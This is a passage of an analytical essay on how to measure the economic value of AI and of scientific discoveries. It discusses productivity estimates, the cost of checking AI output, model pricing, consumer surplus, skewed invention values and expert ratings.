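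In November 2025 Anthropic used the logarithmic version to estimate how much its own models could raise American productivity growth. Its researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The average was 1.4 hours, and Claude estimated that AI saved about 80 percent of the time. The researchers then weighted the savings by each task's share of American wages. They calculated that if everyone adopted these models over ten years, output per hour would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, and total factor productivity by an extra 1.1 points or so.

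Claude's estimates were tested on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Their rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. The test covered only software, so it doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate for lawyers' or teachers' tasks. The estimates also couldn't account for work that users did after the conversation ended.

Two months later, Anthropic (2026) recalculated the 1.8 points under different assumptions, using a million conversations and a separate sample of use by businesses through their own software.

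| Assumption | Extra growth in output per hour, points a year |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Savings reduced for tasks at which Claude fails | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Slow tasks hold back the rest of a job | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Both of these | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Workers can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method, with very rare tasks included | about 5 |

The 1.8 in the last row, which the report discusses in a footnote, doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. A larger sample contains more rare tasks, and each one counts as a further part of the economy that AI speeds up. The researchers left out tasks below a certain frequency, and chose the cut-off that reproduced their earlier answer.

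Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the same theorem and estimated that total factor productivity would rise by about 0.7 percent over the whole ten years. Anthropic's first estimate comes to about 11 percent over the same period, some fifteen times as much.

Most of the gap comes from the saving per task. Acemoglu assumed that AI cuts labour costs by 27 percent, the average from two experiments on writing and customer support. Claude's 80 percent saving means work goes five times as fast, a gain of 161 percent in logarithms, or six times Acemoglu's figure. The rest comes from the share of work affected. Acemoglu estimated that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, while Anthropic's result implies about 11 percent because it assumes universal adoption wherever Claude already has users.

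The experiments behind Acemoglu's 27 percent used models that are now several generations old, so the figure is probably too low for current ones. Claude's estimate of 80 percent is probably too high, because it leaves out checking and correction. Neither estimate includes the effects of faster science. Acemoglu thought AI was unlikely to have large effects on science within ten years, and Anthropic's researchers list innovation among the things their method can't capture.

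### Checking, and the errors that get through

An analyst who accepts an AI's draft without reading it saves more time than one who checks every figure. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that time saved means little unless researchers also report how many extra errors reach whoever uses the work. Lijo combines the two in a break-even cost:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

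If an AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through 3 extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves 600 minutes for each extra error. It is worth using only if fixing one of those errors takes less time than that.

Lijo applies this to an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 percent got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes, but only 60 percent got the right answer. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so GPT-4 was a net benefit only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work. Multiplying hours by wages would have shown a saving of 30 percent, without counting the extra errors.

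Checking also limits how much time even a perfect model can save. OpenAI announced that AI could do the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark about 100 times as fast as experts. The experts took 404 minutes per task on average, but reviewing an answer took 109 minutes, so a person who reviews every answer can work at most 3.7 times as fast. For GPT-5, Lijo estimates a speed-up of between 1.12 and 3.56 times, depending on how much work it takes to fix a bad answer.

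How much checking a better model saves can be worked out under some simple assumptions. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c the cost of missing it and R the cost of repairing it, all in minutes. A worker who knows the model's error rate q and wants to waste as little time as possible should check for

κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R)

Checking isn't worth the time when the model's error rate is below q†. With κ at 5, c at 600 and R at 10, q† is 0.85 percent. The worker should spend about 18 minutes checking a model that errs 30 percent of the time and about 6 minutes checking one that errs 3 percent of the time. In both cases, 0.85 percent of the finished work contains an error. The better model therefore saves time, but the finished work doesn't become more accurate until the model's error rate falls below q† and the worker can stop checking.

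People who trust a model too much will appear to save even more time. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers checking company figures in drafts, 30 percent of which contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, no errors got through. When told the rate was 3 percent, they looked up far fewer figures, and 22.5 percent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Contrary to the formula, the reviewers mostly checked everything or nothing. Because they were AI models, the test doesn't show how people behave.

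Hours saved are also a poor guide to scientific progress. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, report a survey of 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. At $60 an hour for 46 weeks, that is worth about $19,000 a year per scientist. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. If scientists spend the saved time thinking of experiments that their laboratories have no room to run, it produces no extra results, even though this measure still values it at $19,000.

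A laboratory that can test five ideas a year might still choose better ones from a list of forty than from a list of twenty, provided its staff can tell which are promising. The survey doesn't show whether longer lists lead to better choices. The hours are also the scientists' own estimates, and such estimates can be wrong. The programmers in METR's trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

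Even if we counted the hours exactly, we would know the cost of the work but little about the value of its result. If an AI does 500 hours of a chemist's work at $60 an hour, it saves $30,000 in labor, whether it finds a catalyst that saves industry $1 billion a year or finds nothing.

### What buyers pay for a better model

Prices provide evidence about what results are worth to the buyer. If a company pays $6 per task for one model when another would do the task for $1, the better answers must be worth at least $5 more to it. If it refuses to pay $9, they are worth less than $8 more. With enough buyers and price changes, economists can estimate a demand curve, which shows how much people would buy at each price. If two models differed only in intelligence, the extra amount buyers would pay for the more intelligent one would be roughly a return to intelligence in money, but in practice models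 also differ in speed, reliability and brand.

The price of a fixed level of AI ability falls quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark scores with model prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that, for the most cost-effective models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At a factor of 7, a job that costs $100 one year costs about $14 the next and $2 the year after.

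Earlier work had found token prices falling by a factor of as much as 1,000 a year at the same benchmark performance. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is lower partly because they priced the whole benchmark run. Newer models often generate many reasoning tokens before they answer, so an answer may not get cheaper even when tokens do.

They attribute the fall to better algorithms, cheaper hardware and competition. To separate these causes, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than the cost of computing. After they also allowed for cheaper chips, prices still fell by a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

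Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and produced more text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, about half of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending per run. Developers presumably expect some customers to pay for the extra ability, but these figures are list prices for running tests and don't measure how much customers bought.

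Competition makes price a poor measure of value. Suppose an answer is worth $100 to a user and costs $2 to produce. A company with no rivals might charge $80. Once a rival offers an equally good model, the price may fall to just over $2, although the answer is still worth $100 to the user. An analyst who measured the value of AI by its price would conclude that most of the value had disappeared, even though users had gained nearly $78 per answer.

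The same thing can happen across a whole market. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent fall in a model's price raises its use by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. If the figure were exactly 1 percent, total spending would stay the same however far prices fell. Suppose users spend $1 billion a year and the price falls to a tenth of its old level. They still spend $1 billion but get ten times as much, and they gain $1 billion × ln 10, or about $2.3 billion a year, none of which appears in the sellers' revenue.

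The price paid for a model is also an imperfect measure of the value of the discoveries it helps make. A drug company will pay more for a model only if it expects to profit from the results, and it may not learn for years whether the model chose good compounds. A mathematician's budget for AI depends on grants and reflects little of what a theorem is worth to everyone else.

### Asking people what they would give up

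Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. For a free service, the surplus is the whole value. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers measured it for several internet services in a 2019 study. They offered people money to go without a service for a period, varied the sum from person to person, and recorded how many accepted. The share who refused at each sum gives a demand curve for a product that has no price. In one experiment, some of the offers were real, and the median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give up the service for a month.

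Collis and Brynjolfsson later reported in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) that American users wanted $98 on average to go without generative AI for a month. With about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024. The main American providers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 estimates that the value to users had risen to $172 billion a year by early 2026.

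These figures come much closer than revenue does to what AI is worth to its users, but they depend on what people are asked. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In the 2019 study, the median values for search engines, email and online maps added up to nearly $30,000 a year, which few households could afford. Losing AI for a month is also different from never having had it, because users have already arranged their work around it.

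More importantly for discoveries, people can value only the benefits they notice. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals knows roughly what that is worth, but doesn't know whether a similar model is helping a laboratory find a drug they will need in 2040, so the $98 doesn't include the value of that drug.

### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. A free chatbot adds almost nothing to GDP directly, however much people like it, and can even reduce it. Someone who writes a legal letter with a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $200 is better off, but recorded spending falls by $200 unless they spend the money on something else. A new data centre, by contrast, adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone ever benefits from the models that run there.

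New goods are hard to measure even when people pay for them. To separate real growth from inflation, statisticians compare the price of the same product in two periods. A drug for a previously untreatable disease has no earlier price, so they normally add it to the price index after launch and track its price from then on. The comparison therefore omits the gain from having a treatment at all, which is most of what patients care about.

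Companies also take time to change how they work. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of invention. The light bulb raised productivity as workplaces installed it, and productivity growth then returned to normal. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and let factory owners rearrange their machines, which no longer had to connect by belts to a central engine. The microscope helped scientists make other discoveries. The paper finds that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but it cites a McKinsey survey in which more than 80 percent of the companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their earnings. If AI turns out to be mainly a microscope, adding up the hours it saves in existing jobs misses the more important part of its value.

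American productivity growth shows no clear break from its past rate so far. BLS figures imply that output per hour in private business outside farming grew by about 2.2 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 2.1 percent a year since 1947 and 1.8 percent since 2019. Growth 0.4 points above the post-2019 average in a single year is well within the usual variation.

A rough calculation shows how long it would take to be sure of a change. Suppose growth in output per hour varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and AI permanently adds g points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with the usual statistical test, economists need about

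(2.8 × 1.5 / g)² years

An effect the size of Anthropic's original 1.8 points would take 5 or 6 years to show in national productivity data. An effect of 1 point would take about 18 years, one of 0.6 points would take 49, and one at Acemoglu's rate would take more than a thousand. Data on individual companies or industries could show an effect sooner. Even a clear rise in national productivity would not prove that AI had caused it.

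A larger effect would show sooner. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths for the American economy. By 2030, GDP exceeds its level without AI by 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the middle one and 32 percent in the extreme one. The paths differ little before 2028. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI is improving and spreading, though Anthropic's economists warn that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

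Faster research contributes little to any of these paths. It raises output per worker by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Physical tasks hold research back in the model, much as they do in Benjamin Jones's, and new ideas add only slowly to the existing stock. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. But if they are roughly right, national accounts for the rest of this decade could show an AI boom but contain almost no information about discoveries.

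### When a single discovery would show up

Suppose that in 2027 an AI finds a compound that controls a chronic disease affecting 100,000 Americans, and saves the chemists 2,000 hours of work. At $60 an hour, that time is worth $120,000. An economist could record that sum within the year, but it would be the same if the compound had failed its trials.

If the compound enters trials at the start of 2028 and takes the average time, the phase 2 results arrive in late 2031. Drug companies would not have good evidence that this AI chooses well until then, and its developer would probably have replaced it several times by that point. The companies might pay more for its successors, but their willingness to pay in 2027 could reflect only what they hoped for.

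Approval would come in early 2035. At $20,000 per patient a year, sales would reach $2 billion, less than 0.01 percent of today's American GDP and far too small to see in any national total. The sales would be easy to find in the company's accounts, but they would leave out what the drug is worth to patients beyond its price.

A survey like Collis and Brynjolfsson's could come closest to measuring the drug's value. If patients would want $100,000 on average to go without the drug for a year, it is worth $10 billion a year, five times its sales. Economists could run this survey only once the discovery had become a product, about eight years later. They couldn't value a proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way, because there is nobody to ask. To get from the drug's yearly benefit to what the AI's discovery added, economists would still have to estimate when patients would have had an equally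 good drug without it.

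## Whether the value is too varied and unpredictable to measure

Economists could value a new drug by asking patients how much they would need to be paid to go without it. Valuing AI progress as a whole would require figures for discoveries in general, and sceptics doubt that such figures can be very informative. A few discoveries hold most of the value, so an average from a small sample can be badly wrong. Nobody can foresee all the uses of a discovery. Some discoveries also differ in kind, so ranking them on a single scale requires a choice of values.

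### A few inventions hold most of the value

*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) compared eight sets of data on what inventions and new companies earned. One set covered 772 German patents that their owners had renewed for the full term. The top tenth of these patents accounted for 88 percent of the total value. In other sets, the top tenth accounted for 92 to 93 percent of the royalties at six American universities, about 60 percent of the gains in two samples of startups, and 48 to 55 percent of the profits from new drugs.

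Leaving out a single case can change the result. Scherer and colleagues calculated that $1,000 invested in each of 110 technology companies that went public in the mid-1980s would have been worth $534,580 in total by the end of 1995. They had missed Microsoft in their first search. The same investment there would have grown to about $130,000, enough to raise the total by almost a quarter.

Economists often describe such data with a Pareto distribution, in which the number of inventions worth at least V is proportional to V^−α. With the exponent α at 1.1, inventions worth ten times as much are about a thirteenth as common. The lower the exponent, the more of the total belongs to the largest cases. If α is above 1, then

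share held by the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

The table applies this to the top 1 percent. The last column shows what happens to the average if, by chance, a sample includes none of them.

| Exponent α | Share held by the top 1% | Expected average without them, as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 79% |
| 4 | 3% | 98% |

A sample of 50 discoveries has a 61 percent chance of including none from the top 1 percent. Suppose α is 1.1 and an evaluator compares two equally good AI models by the average value of 50 discoveries from each. Nearly half the time, only one of the samples will include a discovery from the top 1 percent, and that sample's expected average will be almost six times the other's. The evaluator would then probably conclude, wrongly, that one model was far better.

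The exponents in real data are often lower still. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2007) puts them at about 0.6 to 1 for patent earnings. At or below 1, a Pareto distribution has no finite average, and the average of a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows. For patent citations, which researchers often use as a proxy for value, the exponents were 3 to 5. Citation counts would therefore make inventions look much more equal than their earnings do.

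The value of real inventions can't be infinite, and a Pareto distribution may exaggerate the extremes. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, found that a lognormal distribution fitted the German patents better. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, and the average is always finite but can still be very hard to estimate. If the top tenth of inventions holds 88 percent of the total value, as in the German data, the average is about 20 times the median, and an analyst would need about 40,000 inventions to estimate it with a standard error of 10 percent.

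In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) valued a far larger sample, 1.8 million American patents, using the change in the owners' share prices in the three days from each grant. They estimated how much of each change was due to the patent and multiplied it by the company's market value. They then more than doubled the result, because investors had already expected many of the patents to be granted. The average patent was worth $10.4 million in 1982 dollars, the median was worth $3.2 million, and one in a hundred was worth more than $121 million.

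These patents look less unequal in value than the German ones, but the method probably hides some of the inequality. If a company received several patents on one day, Kogan and colleagues divided the value equally among them. They also attributed only about 1.5 percent of the variation in share prices on those days to patents, which makes the estimates for one company's patents more alike. They valued nearly all patents at between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of the owner's market value, so much of the spread in dollars reflects the size of the companies. The estimates are more useful for calculating totals than for comparing one company's patents.

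Because values are skewed, the number of discoveries can also rise much faster than their total value. If AI doubles the number of discoveries, but all the extra ones come from the least valuable 99 percent, the total value of all discoveries rises by only about a third when α is 1.1. A count of solved mathematical problems can overstate gains in value in the same way.

But skewed values can also make measurement easier. If the top 1 percent of 1,000 discoveries have two-thirds of the value, an economist can measure most of it by studying ten cases carefully. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, similarly advise governments to judge research programmes by their few big successes instead of their many failures. They add that the total remains uncertain even with a large number of projects. The economist also has to know which ten cases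 to study, and that may not be clear for decades.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says* reports on a talk in which the economist Nathan Rosenberg listed inventions that experts had misjudged, including the telephone, the radio, the laser and the computer. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never been important to telephones. By the early 1990s, lasers were sending nearly 1.5 million conversations at once through new fibre optic cables. The lawyers had judged the laser before it was paired with the glass fibre that made it useful for telephones. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* describes Rosenberg's point that an invention's success may depend on other inventions that complement it.

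Before 1950, many people thought a few computers could meet the world's demand, because they saw the computer only as a fast calculator for scientists. An economist who carefully surveyed every customer for calculations would also have underestimated the demand for computers.

Basic research is even harder to value in advance. An essay from BBVA OpenMind calls its benefits "essentially unmeasurable". *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) gives the example of Einstein's theory of general relativity, which turned out to be essential for satellite navigation. Nobody could have included that use in an estimate of the theory's value when Einstein published it in 1915.

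Such distant uses, however, may matter less than they seem to when valuing the time gained by an earlier discovery. The first GPS satellite was launched in 1978. If another physicist had published general relativity ten years later, in 1925, engineers would still have had it in plenty of time. Having the theory ten years earlier added to the value of satellite navigation only if a delay would also have held up other work that the satellites needed.

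The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument against prediction in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

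This argument applies to forecasts of what a discovery will contain, not to forecasts of how many discoveries will come or how soon. A drug company can expect 8 or 9 approvals from 100 typical projects without knowing which compounds will succeed. Mathematicians can predict that someone will eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they don't have the proof. Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as an economist's prediction that one change will follow another under stated conditions.

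Popper's argument also doesn't rule out measuring value afterwards. Economists can estimate what the laser has contributed so far, even though the lawyers guessed badly. If people keep finding new uses, an early estimate will be too low. A valuation in 2030 of the discoveries AI made in 2026 might therefore give a rough minimum, provided it also counts any harm from those discoveries.

A more practical weakness of forecasts from past rates is that they need many similar past cases. Drug approval rates come from a large number of similar projects, but there are not a hundred inventions like the transistor from which to calculate a rate. When values are very skewed, these unusual cases can account for much of the total, so a forecaster may be right about 99 discoveries in 100 and still be wrong about most of the value.

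### Discoveries of different kinds

Even if people could predict everything a discovery would lead to, they would still disagree about which benefits to value. The discovery of DNA's structure gave biologists new questions, such as which change in a gene causes a disease. A better painkiller relieves suffering but may raise no new questions in biology. A monetary value can include the treatments that came from studying DNA, but it includes little of what people gain from understanding heredity.

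Suppose experts score discoveries from 0 to 10 for their benefit to health and for the new questions they open. A drug scores 8 and 2, a laboratory method 8 and 6, and a theorem 1 and 9. The method ranks at least as high as the drug however the two scores are weighted. But the theorem ranks above the method only if health counts for less than 30 percent of the total. How much health should count depends on what people care about, so better data about the discoveries would not settle it.

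Patents already have this problem. IESE Business School describes a Coca-Cola patent for adding gas to drinks on demand. Later patents cited it only four times in a decade, but it ranked in the top 1 percent of its technological class for economic value. Kogan and colleagues describe the opposite case, an IBM patent for reserving a place in the queue for an aeroplane toilet. It received 21 citations, which put it in the top fifth of patents from its year, but it was worth so little to IBM that the company stopped paying to renew it. Few people would call that patent a great scientific advance either, so citations can be a poor measure of scientific value as well as of profit.

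Using a score to guide research can also hinder it. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this in 2011 with simulated robots in a maze. In one version, an evolutionary program kept the robots that ended up closest to the exit and made slightly altered copies of them. In the other, it ignored the exit and kept the robots whose final positions were most unlike those already seen. In a hard maze, the program that looked for novelty found a way out in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for the program that aimed for the exit. Robots that ended near the exit were usually in a dead end, and the route out first led away from the exit.

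Lehman and Stanley argue that the steps that lead to great inventions often don't resemble the result. Time to discovery could miss the value of such steps, because it doesn't count a result that later turns out to solve a different problem. A laboratory that tried to minimise time to discovery might abandon the detours that lead to the most important discoveries.

However, the experiment is evidence only against choosing each step by a score. Lehman and Stanley still had to measure success at the end, and they knew that novelty search worked better because they counted how often the robots reached the exit. Novelty search also rarely succeeded when they removed an outer wall, which let the robots wander off indefinitely.

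Real data suggest that AI may already draw scientists towards familiar questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and identified about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

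To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Random batches of AI papers spanned a 4.63 percent smaller range than random batches of non-AI papers did. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited each other 22 percent less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. The researchers call this pattern "lonely crowds" around popular topics. The AI papers were concentrated in areas with plentiful data.

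The same records therefore suggest a large benefit from AI if we count papers, and a small loss if we measure the range of topics. But the study doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, and a narrow group of papers can add to a field without narrowing it, unless scientists give up other topics to write them. Most of the period studied was also before generative AI.

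The large benefit to individual scientists is uncertain too. Those who adopt AI may already have been more ambitious or better funded. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

### The average return to all research

Jones and Summers avoid having to identify the important discoveries by valuing all of them together. They imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, but reaches every later level of income a year late. The benefit of a dollar of research is

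(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate, and x / y is the share of income that goes to research. In the United States, g has been about 1.8 percent and research spending about 2.7 percent of income. With a discount rate of 5 percent, income that is 1.8 percent higher for ever is worth 36 percent of one year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar.

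This calculation addresses much of the sceptical case. It includes the cost of every failed project and the benefits of the rare successes. It also includes the computer's unforeseen uses, because they raised income whether or not anyone expected them.

But it attributes all growth in income per person to research and assumes that the benefits arrive at once. If they take 20 years on average, the return falls to $4.90. If people must also invest in new machines and buildings to use new ideas, it falls to between $4 and $5.30. On the other hand, official statistics understate improvements in products and omit most of the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a cautious estimate and think that $10 or even $20 is plausible.

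Their calculation gives no separate return for drugs, mathematics or research with AI. Applying the $13.30 to an AI company's research budget assumes that the company's research is worth as much per dollar as past research was on average. Even a century of growth includes only a few inventions as important as electricity or the computer, so it is a small sample of the largest ones.

An average return can also differ greatly from the return to extra research, which is what AI would add. Jones and Summers estimate that an extra dollar of research spending returns about $4 to $11, depending on how quickly additional research becomes less productive. In their most pessimistic case, doubling the research effort produces only 17 percent more innovation. By the same formula, a hundredfold increase would produce less than three times as much. Nobody has observed an increase that large, so past returns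 are a weak guide to what millions of AI researchers would achieve.

### Expert ratings and later uptake

Experts can compare particular discoveries, which an average for the whole economy can't do. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* notes that colleagues already judge most physicists, chemists and biologists qualitatively. In 2018, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen showed physicists many pairs of discoveries that had won a Nobel Prize and asked them to choose the more important one in each pair. Enough of these choices produce a ranking without a unit of measurement. Evaluators could mix recent discoveries by AI with older human ones and ask experts to compare them in the same way.

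However, the experts would know how the older discoveries had turned out, and would have to guess about the recent ones. The evidence on such guesses is mixed. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found in 2015 that, among American medical research grants that won funding, a reviewers' score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer related patents. But Jones and Summers cite a study of a prominent venture capital firm in which the partners' first scores barely predicted which startups would earn money. Reviewers may be able to recognise competent work but not pick the rare success that accounts for most of the value.

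Experts in one field can also share a blind spot. If evaluators had asked ten telephone lawyers about the laser instead of just one, all ten would probably have given the same answer. A panel should therefore include people who might use a discovery as well as people who could have made it.

Another approach is to wait and see whether later researchers build on a result. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) compared the texts of patents from 1840 to 2010 and rated a patent as important if it differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. The ratings predicted future citations and agreed well with market values. This works for patents from 1900 because we can compare them with later ones, but an AI's patent from 2026 won't have a useful score for years.

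A historical backtest avoids the wait by treating an earlier date as the present. Mao (2026), in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, built an AI system that looks for conflicts and weak points in published research, has a person check them, and turns them into research questions. Mao gave it only evidence from before 2021 about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, then looked for the ten questions it produced in papers from 2021 to 2026. Those papers had answered two questions and partly addressed seven. The last was still open, but scientists had raised it independently.

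The most impressive question concerned a planet that appeared to have unusually little water in its atmosphere. Working only from evidence published before 2021, the system asked whether this was real or a product of the method of analysis. Other researchers corrected the result only in 2025, when they reanalysed the data and found a normal amount of water.

Ten questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and Mao had no comparison group. Questions copied from the last paragraph of review articles might have done just as well, because scientists were already studying these planets intensively. Mao also searched for later papers about the same planets, which made some match likely, and an AI model judged the matches. The language model behind the system may have been trained on papers published after 2020. A better test would use hundreds of questions and a model trained only on earlier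 text, and compare its questions with ones that scientists had proposed at the time.

Even a well-designed backtest measures what scientists chose to work on, so a popular question with plenty of data would pass and a valuable one that everyone ignored would fail. If AI tools draw scientists towards the same popular topics, later uptake could rise without the questions getting any better. Lehman and Stanley's objection would apply directly to an AI trained to score highly on such a test.

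### Deciding without an exact value

Someone choosing what to fund doesn't always need an exact figure. If a dollar of research brings at least $4 in benefits, a government has a reason to spend more on it whether the true figure is $4 or $20. A laboratory choosing between two equally expensive AI models can pick the one whose results experts consistently prefer, without knowing how much better those results are.

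This approach fails when the possible ranges overlap. Suppose a laboratory must choose between a project certain to produce $20 million in benefits and one with a 1 percent chance of a breakthrough worth between $1 billion and $10 billion. The second project's expected value is between $10 million and $100 million, so it could be worth anywhere from half to five times as much as the first. This problem will often arise in research with very skewed returns, because most of the expected value lies in the outcomes that are hardest to estimate.

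Rankings can't be added up. If experts rank discovery A above B and B above C, we still don't know whether A is worth more than B and C together. For example, a research group might make one major discovery in a year while an AI system makes 200 minor ones for the same money. Experts could agree on how to rank all 201 discoveries and still be unable to tell from the ranking whether the group or the AI system was the better use of the money.
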